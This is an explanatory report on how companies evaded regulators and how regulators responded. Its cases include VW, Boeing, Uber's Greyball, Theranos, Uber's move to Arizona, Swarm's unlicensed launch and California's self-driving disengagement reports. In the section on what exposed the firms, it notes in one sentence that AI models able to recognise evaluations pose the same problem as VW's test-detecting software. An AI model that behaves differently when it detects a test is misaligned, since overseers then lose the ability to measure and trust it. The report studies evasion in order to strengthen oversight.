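- In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Manufacturing Dive lists the terms: a second $243.6 million fine, at least $455 million of spending on compliance and safety, and an independent monitor.
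- In December 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, partly because of how the department planned to choose the monitor.
- In 2025 the department replaced the deal with an agreement not to prosecute, and in November O'Connor granted its request to dismiss the charge.

Boeing therefore has no conviction over MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The grounding of the MAX, which lasted 20 months in the United States, cost the company far more than the criminal case.

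Before letting the 737 MAX fly again, the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator and made Boeing redesign MCAS to compare readings from two sensors. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and giving the FAA more control over company employees who act on the agency's behalf. The FAA did not cap Boeing's production until 2024, after a panel blew off a MAX in flight.

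### Uber's Greyball

Taxi regulators often check compliance by ordering a ride. In December 2014 Uber launched in Portland, Oregon, without permission while the city was still working on its rules. City officers used the app to find drivers and catch them carrying passengers illegally.

Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify people who appeared to be enforcement officers and show them a false version of its app. According to Consumerist's *Uber Also Used ‘Greyball’ Software To Evade City Transportation Officials* (2017), the tool used their location, phone model, credit card information and behaviour, including social media profiles. The false app displayed "ghost" cars that could not respond to requests and hid the locations of real cars.

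Uber tagged 17 accounts in Portland, 16 of which belonged to government officials, according to The Register's *Portland posts full report on Uber's dirty dealings with Greyball* (2017). The Portland Mercury reports that Uber denied 29 ride requests from 5 to 19 December, 26 of them from a single account. The officers would have been harder to spot if they had varied their accounts. But a refused ride looks the same as a shortage of cars, so they could not prove what was happening.

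More than two years later, on 3 March 2017, The New York Times reported that Uber had deceived authorities around the world for years, based on documents and interviews with current and former employees. The City of Portland's *Audit recommendations resonate in wake of Uber news* (2017) discussed the article, and the city's transportation bureau began an investigation. The bureau found that Uber had apparently stopped using Greyball in Portland in about April 2015, when it began to operate there legally.

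Uber promised to stop using the tool against officials, and Portland imposed no fine. The Drive's *Uber Used ‘Greyball’ Software to Evade 16 Government Officials, Portland Probe Finds* reports that the city found no evidence that Lyft, Uber's main competitor, had blocked officials.

Portland had already changed its rules by then. The bureau's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) explains that the city's 2015 pilot programme banned companies from blocking officials in their apps. The permanent rules, in force since January 2016, require companies and drivers to submit to compliance audits on request. An audit can use records of all trips, so officers no longer depend only on what they see on their own phones.

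In September 2017, Transport for London refused to renew Uber's licence for four reasons, one of which was how the company had explained Greyball. Uber denied having used it to evade officials in London. The company kept operating while it appealed, and in June 2018 a magistrate granted it a 15-month licence with conditions, including regular independent reports on its compliance. Uber paid £425,000 towards Transport for London's legal costs. It is hard to say how much Greyball contributed to this outcome, but London's use of the licence put far more pressure on Uber than Portland's report did.

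### Theranos

Theranos, a California start-up, said it could run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger. A laboratory that tests patients' blood needs a certificate under a federal law, CLIA. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces this law through inspections, which state officials often carry out. An outside body also checks laboratories' accuracy by sending them samples, which they must test in the same way as patients' blood.

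John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who broke the story, describes how Theranos got around both checks. Its Newark laboratory had conventional machines from other manufacturers upstairs and the company's own device, the Edison, downstairs. When a state inspector visited in December 2013, staff showed her the upstairs part, and managers told employees not to use the door to the downstairs part while she was there. Theranos also ran the outside samples for the accuracy checks on conventional machines, even for tests that it ran on the Edison for patients.

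Former employees exposed it. Several, including a former laboratory director, talked to Carreyrou. In September 2015 Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory, wrote to CMS about what she had seen there. CMS inspectors arrived later that month, and Carreyrou's first article appeared in October.

The inspectors found that the laboratory failed five conditions for its certificate, according to BioPharma Dive, and Theranos twice submitted corrections that it claimed had solved the problems. In March 2016, CMS proposed sanctions over what it called "immediate jeopardy", meaning serious danger to patients (CMS, 2016). Theranos withdrew two years of Edison results, according to FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*, but CMS still found its response inadequate. In July, Theranos announced that CMS was revoking the certificate, fining the company and banning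 its owners and operators from running any laboratory for at least two years.

Theranos then closed its laboratories. Becker's Hospital Review's *Blood test license revoked at second Theranos lab* reports that CMS told the company in January 2017 that closing its Arizona laboratory did not exempt it from sanctions there. In a settlement three months later, CMS withdrew the revocations and accepted a $30,000 fine, and Theranos agreed to stay out of the laboratory business for two years. The fine was trivial, but without the right to test blood the company had little to sell, and it dissolved in 2018. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and its former president, Ramesh Balwani, went to prison for fraud.

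The rules changed less after the Theranos scandal than after the others. Theranos had sold most of its tests without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because the agency generally did not review tests that a laboratory designed and ran itself. The FDA issued a rule in 2024 to bring such tests under review, but a federal court struck it down the next year.

### What exposed them

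| Firm | What the regulator saw | Where the contrary evidence came from | Time until exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VW (smaller engines) | Laboratory tests | University road tests, then an employee | About seven years |
| Boeing | An outdated account of MCAS | Two crashes, then internal messages | About two years |
| Uber, in Portland | A false version of the app | Current and former employees | 27 months |
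| Theranos | Conventional machines | Former employees | Just under two years |

In every case the contrary evidence came from a source that the firm did not control. Testing a product in real use works only if neither the firm nor the product can tell that it is a test. Portland's officers used real phones on real streets, but their check failed because Uber recognised them. The West Virginia team succeeded because VW's software was designed to detect laboratory tests, and driving a Passat on a mountain road did not match those conditions. AI models that can recognise evaluations present the same difficulty.

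The road tests showed that something was wrong with VW's cars, but an employee had to explain what it was. At Theranos, former staff could tell inspectors where to look, and the inspectors then found failures that the company could not explain away. But regulators can't count on insiders coming forward. VW engineers objected to the defeat device in 2006 and raised concerns again before managers approved the steering-wheel feature in 2013, but no employee told the American regulators until August 2015.

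These four cases are all concealments that failed, and we can't tell from them how many succeeded. They imply about four hidden cases if half of all such schemes come to light, but 36 if only one in ten does. The list probably also makes outside detection look more effective than it is, because each product left traces beyond the company's control, such as exhaust fumes, wreckage or a patient's test result. A firm whose product runs only on its own premises, and whose employees stay loyal, would be much less likely to appear on the list.

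Regulators have to test products that nobody has complained about to find out how much cheating they are missing. The EPA did something close to this in September 2015, when it began testing 2015 and 2016 diesel models across the market. Within six weeks it accused VW, Audi and Porsche of cheating with their larger engines as well. Those engines had been on sale with a defeat device since 2009, and CARB had approved the latest ones seven months earlier.

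## What happens when a developer moves to a more permissive place?

A developer that can't persuade a regulator to exempt it from a rule, and would rather not break the rule, can take its product somewhere else. This is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing a place or legal form because its rules are lighter, and it is usually legal. The rule stays in force in the place the developer left, but it restrains the developer only if the developer still needs something from the regulator there.

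### Uber in Arizona

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had already invited Uber when the company trucked its Volvos out of San Francisco in December 2016, after its dispute with California's DMV. "Arizona welcomes Uber self-driving cars with open arms and wide open roads," he said in a statement quoted by Galvan (2016) in *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) presented the absence of "special permits or licensing" as one of the state's attractions.

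Uber may have been heading to Arizona anyway. Harris, in *Uber Could Be First to Test Completely Driverless Cars in Public*, reports that Ducey had announced his 2015 executive order on self-driving cars at a joint press conference with the company. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*, reports that Uber also had a research partnership with the University of Arizona, and that it declined to say whether the trouble in San Francisco had prompted the move.

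The 2015 order required only that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, could direct the car if necessary. On 1 March 2018 Ducey signed another order, requiring companies that ran cars with nobody inside to send the state a written statement that the cars met a few basic conditions. The transport department had no process for checking these statements. Uber always kept an operator in the car, so it never had to submit anything.

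On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

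The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it could not recognize that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and then not to brake hard at all if doing so could no longer prevent the crash. The car therefore relied on the operator to brake, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

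NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for removing or neglecting the backups that might have caught her mistake:

- Uber switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during tests, because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.
- In autumn 2017 Uber cut the crew from two operators to one, which let it run more cars.
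- It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though the checks it did make had caught 18 people breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

Arizona had no testing rule against any of these decisions. The NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor, along with the pedestrian's drug impairment.

It is less clear that a California permit would have saved her, because California required operators to be trained but did not require a second operator. Pennsylvania's guidance of July 2018 addressed the problem more directly because the officials who wrote it had studied the Tempe crash. Anyone testing above 25 mph needed either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one.

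Uber stopped its tests everywhere the day after the crash, so it was no longer testing in Arizona when Ducey suspended its right to do so a week later. In December 2018 Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh under a Pennsylvania permit, on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph and with two operators. Pennsylvania's permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied for one, and the state had sent all six applications back for more information.

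Arizona kept its rules, and in November 2019 other companies could still test there exactly as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that the state require a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention, and have experts review each application before granting a permit. Instead, a 2021 law turned much of the March 2018 order into statute, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

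### Swarm's launch from India

Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, wanted to connect devices through dozens of satellites, each a quarter the size of a standard 10-centimetre cubesat. To communicate with them, it needed authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio. The FCC turned down Swarm's first four satellites because they were too small to track reliably, which would make it harder for other operators to avoid them. A month later, in January 2018, Swarm launched all four on an Indian rocket.

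Swarm admitted this only after the FCC had found out, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018). On 7 March an FCC official emailed Swarm that the agency was setting aside another authorisation it had already granted, for four more satellites that Swarm had planned to launch with the company Rocket Lab. Serafini (2018), in *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside*, explained that the agency needed to assess how the apparent launch affected Swarm's "qualifications to be a Commission licensee".

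Swarm settled in December 2018. It admitted breaking the law, paid $900,000 and accepted a five-year compliance plan. For three years, it also had to tell the FCC before each launch which rocket it would use and where the launch would take place (Henry, 2018, *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch*).

The FCC's enforcement staff had first negotiated a smaller penalty, which a majority of commissioners rejected. One of them wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* that even the larger penalty was "probably not significant enough to deter future behavior". He expected the bad press to be a stronger deterrent.

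The suspended authorisation probably hurt more than the fine too, because Swarm needed the FCC's permission for everything it planned to do after the launch. Swarm could launch once from India without the FCC, but its satellites had to exchange data with the ground, and it had communicated with them illegally for more than a week from stations in Georgia. In a later filing, Swarm planned to download data in California and Georgia, both under the FCC's jurisdiction. Harris reports in *Swarm Wants to Fly the Sky With Tiny Cubesats* that Swarm then applied to run a commercial service for the United States alone.

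Swarm got that permission in September 2018, when the FCC approved three new satellites only about six months after setting aside the earlier grant. Sara Spangelo, Swarm's chief executive, wrote that December that the US Air Force and the tracking company LeoLabs had consistently tracked all seven of its satellites, including the four illegal ones. If so, the forbidden launch supplied some of the evidence that the application had lacked. But Swarm had risked other people's satellites, and it could not have brought its own back if the FCC had been right about tracking.

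### How four states treat robotaxis now

American states still differ widely in what they ask of a company that wants to run robotaxis with nobody at the wheel.

| State | Permission needed | What it rests on | How the state can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | DMV permits in stages, plus a CPUC permit | Test miles and a safety case that officials review | Suspension, revocation or targeted restriction |
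| Nevada | Permit from the state transportation authority | An approved operating area, inspections and insurance | Fleet caps and approval of changes |
| Texas | Authorisation from the state motor vehicle department | The company's own statement | Suspension, revocation or restriction, after a chance to correct |
| Arizona | Written statement and a plan for dealing with police, plus a ride-hailing permit | The company's own statement | Cease-and-desist letter if papers are missing; suspension of registrations on safety grounds |

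California remains the strictest of the four, and its 2026 rules also address traffic violations by cars with no driver to ticket. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Texas has changed its rules the most. A 2025 law requires companies to get an authorisation before operating driverless vehicles commercially, and the state began enforcing it on 28 May 2026 (TxDMV, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026). Applicants confirm six points, including that the vehicle can obey traffic law, carries a recording device and can reach a safe state if its driving system fails. The authorisation is free and never expires. A company that keeps a human driver in the car doesn't need one,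 so the law would not have covered Uber's tests in Tempe either.

Sanctions in Texas are slow. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* sets out a procedure for cases in which a vehicle has caused serious injury or is likely to. The department first gives the company time to correct the fault. If the company doesn't certify that it has done so, the department issues a decision, which takes effect only once it is final. The company can then ask for a hearing, and if the hearing doesn't happen within 60 days, the company automatically gets its authorisation back. California's officials must act at once on an imminent hazard, whereas a company in Texas can keep driving while it corresponds with the department about the same fault.

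Nevada reviews companies before they start operating. In August 2026 it approved applications from Tesla, Waymo and Aviari Services to carry paying passengers without drivers in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. The Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) lists first-year caps of 5,000 vehicles for Tesla and 1,000 each for the other two. The companies must report crashes and get approval before changing where or how they operate. A cap limits the damage one software fault can do across a fleet, though Tesla's cap still allows a large fleet. In February 2026, Tesla still had only an entry-level testing permit in California.

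Arizona has tightened its rules a little. A company testing with a safety driver now fills in an online form, which Uber never had to do, and affirms that only trained and authorised people will operate the cars. Tesla submitted its declaration on 19 September 2025 and had approval within days, according to ABC15's *Tesla gains ADOT approval to test autonomous vehicles in Arizona*. But state law makes it hard for officials to ask for much more. It leaves enforcement to two agencies and forbids them to adopt "unduly burdensome" rules, according to FindLaw's *§ 28-9706. Autonomous vehicles; fees prohibited; exceptions; enforcement*. A 2026 Arizona Senate bill, *autonomous vehicles; safety; data*, proposed a system much closer to California's, with prior approval of operating areas, quarterly safety reports, independent audits and fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation.

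The more permissive states have tightened their rules since 2018. Texas and Arizona now know who is operating driverless cars and have a procedure for stopping them, but neither requires a company to show that its cars are safe before putting them on the road.

### Should places compete on safety rules?

The argument for letting states compete is that nobody knew in 2016 which rules would make self-driving tests safe, and any mistakes in a single national rule would have applied everywhere. If states try different rules, a company with a good product doesn't have to wait for the slowest regulator, and cautious states can see what happens elsewhere before they decide. The Goldwater Institute, which favours Arizona's approach, counts 13 companies that have obtained the state's permission. The NTSB, which criticised Arizona, conceded that no comprehensive study had measured whether any state's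 rules improved safety, and that California's and Pennsylvania's might not be the best.

An experiment needs measurements, though, and Arizona didn't collect any. It did not require Uber to report how often its operators took over driving or how closely it supervised them. Other states learned from Arizona because a woman died and a federal agency spent 20 months finding out why. The quarterly reports in the 2026 bill would support this argument better than another decade of permissive testing, because they would give both the miles driven and the number of collisions.

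The main objection is that the people who bear the risk didn't choose it. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. What Uber learned there would have helped it sell rides everywhere, but the danger fell on people crossing the street in Tempe. Competition between jurisdictions is much easier to defend when the harm stays where the decision was made, as it does with roads. Arizonans elected Ducey and could have voted him out, which is a reasonable defense if voters know what is being tested on them. That defense doesn't work for Swarm, because a collision in orbit could have destroyed satellites belonging to people in any country, whatever the Indian or American authorities had agreed to.

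Critics also worry that strict places will weaken their rules to keep companies from leaving. Ducey encouraged that fear when he said in Fox 10 Phoenix's *Uber decision could have big impact on Arizona* that companies were "fleeing California". About 20 companies held California testing permits at the time, and by January 2019 the state had approved 62 while keeping its permit requirement. Google's self-driving company and General Motors were already testing in Arizona as well in 2016, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock*, so some firms were adding a second state rather than leaving California.

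Permit counts are weak evidence on relocation, because a company can hold a permit in California and do its riskiest driving in Phoenix. A systematic test would track where each company drove before and after a state changed its rules, and separate the effect of the rules from the effects of weather, wages and the number of potential customers. Neither the permit counts nor Uber's move provides that comparison. The counts are enough to reject Ducey's claim of a general flight, but not to show that safety rules had no effect on where companies tested.

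### Which powers survive a move?

Control of a large market is probably the most dependable leverage a regulator has over a developer that leaves. Less than three months after leaving California, Uber said it would apply for the state's permit, and any company that wants to sell driverless rides in Los Angeles or San Francisco eventually has to satisfy the DMV. But this leverage works slowly. It gives California no say over what happens in Tempe in the meantime, and it is useless against a company that can make its money elsewhere. The FCC used its control of the American market more effectively by treating Swarm's launch from India as evidence about whether the company was fit to hold an American licence. A state could similarly ask applicants about their crashes and suspensions in other states, so that a company could not escape its record by moving.

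Regulators can also act against the firm itself if its staff, equipment or legal home stay within their reach. Swarm sent its satellites abroad but kept its ground stations at home. American states have less of this power because a car company can move its test fleet to another state and still be an American company. Federal law can still apply after such a move. xAI, for example, was sued under the Clean Air Act after it set up turbines in Mississippi. But there was no comparable federal rule on testing self-driving cars for Uber to break. After the Tempe crash, NTSB recommended a modest one that would require every company testing on public roads to send NHTSA a safety assessment, and require NHTSA to evaluate it.

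Cooperation between regulators is the hardest to arrange because the place that attracts a developer gains jobs and investment by refusing to cooperate. Arizona welcomed Uber within a day of California taking its cars off the road. The NTSB could only ask the association of state motor vehicle administrators to tell its members about the crash and encourage them to require applications. Private companies sometimes have better reasons to help. Spaceflight, the firm that arranged Swarm's ride on the Indian rocket, had relied on its customers to get their own licences. After the scandal, it said it would check for licences before launch.

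## Did California's disengagement reports work?

Since 2014, California, unlike Arizona, had required every company testing self-driving cars to report its disengagements, and it published the figures. Disengagement counts became the industry's best-known statistic, although the companies had considerable control over them. The state dropped this requirement in 2026, largely because the companies asked it to.

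### What companies had to report

The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, counted two kinds of disengagement in tests with a safety driver. Either the car detected a failure of its own technology and the system switched off, or safe operation required the driver to switch the system off and take "immediate manual control". For a driverless car, a disengagement counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

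Each permit holder sent the DMV a report by 1 January covering the 12 months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the report gave the type of road, who or what started it, and the cause, in language a non-technical reader could follow. It also listed how many miles each car drove autonomously each month.

These reports covered only part of what the companies did. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) explains that they left out simulations, tests in other states, commercial trips under a deployment permit and any system below level 3, such as the "Full Self-Driving" that Tesla's customers were testing. The rule also set no maximum number of disengagements, so a company with 10,000 complied as long as it reported them.

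### How the reports became a league table

Publication put pressure on companies, because every winter journalists divided each company's miles by its disengagements and ranked the results. For 2018, Waymo came first with 11,154 miles per disengagement, and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise came second with 5,205. Apple averaged 1.1 miles and Uber 0.4. Companies also quoted the figure when it favored them. Google reported that its cars had gone from 785 miles per disengagement of one type in late 2014 to 5,318 a year later, according to Automotive Fleet.

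The DMV has said that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". A news article on the 2018 figures, *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, also warned that companies had so much leeway in reporting that the results could mislead. By early 2020, complaints were widespread enough for the transport journalist Hawkins to title an article *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt had just published an essay calling it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Cruise ranked near the top of the table at the time, so Vogt was not simply excusing poor results.

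Even if every company counted honestly, small counts could make the ranking unreliable. For 2019 the Chinese company Baidu overtook Waymo, with 18,050 miles per disengagement against 13,219, but Baidu had only six disengagements in 108,300 miles. If disengagements happen independently at a steady rate, a count of six is compatible with a true average of about two to 13 over that distance. Baidu's true figure could therefore have been anywhere from 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, and Waymo's figure is well inside that range.

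### Who decides what counts?

A more serious problem was the phrase "when the safe operation of the vehicle requires". Applying it meant judging what would have happened if the driver had done nothing, and the company made that judgement itself, often by replaying the event in a simulator.

A hypothetical company's cars drive 100,000 miles in a year, and its safety drivers take control 200 times. If the company reports every takeover, it has 500 miles per disengagement. But suppose its engineers replay the takeovers and conclude that the car would have coped in 180 of them. The company then reports only 20 disengagements, or 5,000 miles for each, which looks ten times better even though the cars drove the same way. The engineers may be right about most of the 180, but readers of the published report can't tell because it leaves those takeovers out.

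Google's first report shows how much this filter could remove. The company wrote that its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, nearly always for routine reasons, and it reported 341 disengagements. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, notes that the technology failed in 272 of these and that drivers took over for safety reasons in the other 69. The rule was meant to exclude routine disengagements, since a driver taking over to park for lunch is not evidence about the car's safety, but only Google could check which disengagements it had treated as routine.

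Apple changed which disengagements it counted in the middle of a reporting year. Between April 2017 and June 2018 it counted practically all of them. Drivers initiated 40,198 and the software 36,359 in 24,604 miles, or about three a mile. Apple told the DMV that its approach was conservative and that its drivers took control whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities. From July 2018 it counted only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. It reported 28 of these in the next 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles.

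Apple's reported disengagement rate had improved more than 6,000-fold. Some of this may have been real progress, but nobody outside the company could tell how much was due to the change in counting. The next year Apple reported one disengagement every 118 miles.

Companies could also improve the figure by choosing easier roads. Suppose two companies use the same software, which needs help once every 10,000 miles on freeways and once every 1,000 miles in a city. The company that does 90% of its driving on freeways will report about 5,300 miles per disengagement. The one that does 90% of its driving in the city will report about 1,100, though it is probably learning more. The reports listed the type of road for each disengagement but broke down miles only by car and month, so nobody could use them to calculate a separate rate for city streets.

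The worst incentive was for companies to encourage safety drivers to delay taking over. A cautious driver who took over early added a disengagement that might have been avoided by waiting to see whether the car recovered on its own. Waiting could therefore improve a company's ranking, but it made the test more dangerous for everyone nearby. The reports can't show whether any company encouraged it, because they list only the takeovers that happened.

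### What researchers learned from them

The reports were still the largest public collection of self-driving failures, and researchers used them for questions that did not require ranking anybody.

*Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) analyzed the first batch of reports, which also recorded how quickly drivers took over. Drivers took 0.83 seconds on average, but their reaction times increased as the miles added up, which the researchers took as a sign that drivers were coming to trust the system more.

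In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues studied the causes of 5,328 disengagements by 144 cars over about 1.1 million miles. They used software to sort the companies' written explanations by type of fault, and attributed 64% to the machine-learning systems that perceive the surroundings and decide what to do. This is probably the most useful finding from the reports, because it suggests that better hardware alone would not fix most failures. However, it depends on explanations that the companies wrote themselves, often in a few words.

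*Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020), the largest of the three studies, covered 159,840 disengagements over about 3.7 million miles. It used a statistical model on a subset of them to examine whether the human or the system had initiated each one. Disengagements on ordinary streets were more likely than those on freeways to have been initiated by the human. One reading is that the cars were worse at detecting when they were in trouble in complicated traffic, so removing the driver there would be riskier than the total number of disengagements implies.

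The study's total is also skewed because companies decided for themselves what counted as a disengagement. Apple and Uber each reported about 70,000 disengagements for 2018. They drove well under a tenth of the miles but reported nearly nine-tenths of the disengagements, mainly because they counted a larger share of such events.

Federal officials also found the reports useful. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used them to build a first classification of the causes of disengagements, as a step towards defining the crash problem of self-driving cars.

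### What did the reports achieve?

The disengagement reports gave the public a regular record of who was testing and how much. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California* (2021) could report that testing with a safety driver had fallen by about 800,000 miles in a year. By 2025 the total for all testing permits was above 9 million miles. Mileage is much harder to reinterpret than a disengagement, and it is needed to calculate a crash rate.

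The record also let outsiders use the companies' own figures against them. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* used those figures to oppose driverless operation. That is a fair use of the data, because a company that reports that its drivers often have to step in should have to explain why it no longer needs them.

Permit holders also had to keep data on every disengagement from the day they received a permit, and the DMV used the reports to discuss with them what was going wrong and how they were fixing it. But the duty to keep data, like the count, covered only disengagements as the rule defined them, so this rule did not require a company to keep evidence of a takeover it judged unimportant.

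I would call the reports a success as a public record and a failure as a measure of safety.

### Why California replaced them

The California DMV at first planned to make the reports stricter. In April 2025 it proposed collecting them monthly instead of yearly, with standard categories. Companies would have had to include takeovers that a simulation later showed to be unnecessary, so all 200 takeovers in the invented example would have been reported to the state.

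The self-driving truck developers Aurora, Kodiak and Stack criticised the proposal, and Stack and Kodiak argued that disengagements were not reliable indicators of safety. Volkswagen suggested hard braking, system failures and traffic violations as better measures. The California DMV described the industry as "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which explained the revised proposal of December 2025, accepted the argument that disengagement reports captured too many routine events. The rules adopted in April 2026 do not require disengagement reports and include all three measures Volkswagen suggested.

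Some legislators had instead proposed extending disengagement reports to commercial service, according to a California Legislature summary. Their 2024 bill, *AB3061*, found that the DMV's data were inconsistent with what the same companies gave the federal regulator, but it did not become law. The best argument against the 2026 change is in the DMV's own first proposal. If the problem was that companies filtered their takeovers, the state could have collected all of them and done the filtering itself. The DMV would then have had to sort through many routine events, and the companies would have had more paperwork.

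The DMV did not give the industry everything. It refused to let companies report on their tests quarterly, and it kept stranded cars and system failures as separate categories. The main replacements are these:

| Measure | What the company reports | How it could flatter itself |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, in tests with a safety driver | Takeovers in response to a malfunction that stops the system driving reliably | Call the takeover precautionary |
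| Immobilisations, in driverless cars | Stops after which a person has to move the car | Have remote staff guide the car until it moves |
| Hard braking, in all tests | Braking above a set force, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | Make the car brake later or more gently |
| Miles travelled | Self-driven miles on public roads | Add easy miles |

Companies had 120 days after the rules took effect to start reporting their tests, so there is hardly any data yet to judge the new measures by.

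### Can companies game the new measures?

The first one still lets the company make the initial decision about what counts, with the same incentive to decide in its own favour, and in one respect it is worse than the old rule. Under the old rule, a takeover counted if safety required it, whatever the reason. Now the driver must have responded to a "malfunction or degradation" of the system. Suppose a car with working sensors and computers misjudges where a pedestrian is going, as Uber's did in Tempe, and the driver brakes in time. The company could say that nothing malfunctioned and the driver was being careful, even though the DMV's list of causes includes software issues and the actions of other road users, which suggests that the DMV wants such cases reported.

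Immobilisations are harder to hide because other people see them. The DMV added them after receiving reports in 2021 and 2022 of driverless cars stopping in the road. If a car blocks a street for 20 minutes, someone will probably call the police or film it. Companies can keep the number down by having remote staff help stuck cars move again, but that also clears the road, so this kind of gaming is mostly harmless.

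Hard braking leaves the least room for interpretation. Companies must report braking that slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), at a rate of more than 5 metres per second squared, for at least half a second. A computer can find every such event in the car's data, without anyone having to judge what might have happened otherwise. After the industry commented on the original proposal, the DMV removed a requirement that companies explain each event. It also added a minimum speed limit, so the measure now misses hard braking on most residential streets.

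Engineers can design a car to stay just under a precise threshold. For braking, this could be dangerous, because a company that wants fewer reportable events has a reason to delay hard braking, as Uber did in Tempe. The evidence the DMV cited for the threshold is also about human drivers. It came from insurers and road-safety studies that link hard braking to riskier drivers, who often brake hard because they noticed something late. A computer may be right to brake hard, for example when a child runs into the road.

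Reporting several measures gives some protection against manipulation, because a company can't easily make them all look good without improving the car. For example, a company that softens its braking too far should have more collisions, which it must also report.

### What would make such a measure usable?

A regulator can rely on a company's own count when counting requires little judgment. A company can measure whether a car slowed by 3 metres per second, but to report that safety required a takeover, it must judge what would have happened without one. A regulator that needs such judgments should ask the company to list every takeover and say whether it thinks safety required each one.

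It also needs a way to see what the company left out. The DMV can demand more information about a system failure that a company has reported, but if the company omits a takeover, the DMV has no report to ask about. Even a small random check would help. If 18 of the invented company's 180 excluded takeovers should have counted, a regulator that examined the recordings of 30 chosen at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 18. For this to work, the company has to keep the recordings of every takeover, including those it considers trivial.

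Companies must face consequences when a false entry is found. The 2026 rules help by letting the DMV suspend, revoke or restrict a deployment permit over misleading information in any submission; the earlier wording covered less. The DMV can also compare companies' figures with police notices of traffic violations. The rules do not provide for random checks of the takeovers that companies decide not to report.

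## When does mandatory incident reporting work?

A crash is harder to explain away than a disengagement because it usually leaves damage and witnesses. NHTSA issues no permits for self-driving cars, so it relies heavily on incident reports. A developer must send these reports to a regulator within a set time after a crash, failure or other defined event.

### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order to 108 companies in June 2021, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The order binds only the manufacturers, software developers and fleet operators that NHTSA names, currently 106. They must report certain crashes on public roads if a self-driving system or a level 2 driver-assistance system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A company therefore can't omit a crash on the grounds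 that the software handed back control at the last moment.

The definitions also close loopholes that companies had used elsewhere. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a prototype counts as self-driving if the finished system is meant to drive itself, so Uber's San Francisco argument would have failed. Tesla has fewer crashes to report because it labels its system level 2, but it isn't exempt from reporting. A company has "notice" of a crash once it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and it must report without waiting to verify the facts.

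| Type of crash | Deadline before June 2025 | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | One day | Five days |
| Airbag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away only, self-driving system | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away only, level 2 system | Five days | No report |
| Other damage, self-driving system | Monthly | Monthly, with minor cases of being hit left out |

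A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. A hundred reports that were each 50 days late would reach the cap. The cap is less than a day's revenue for Tesla, which takes in more than $90 billion a year.

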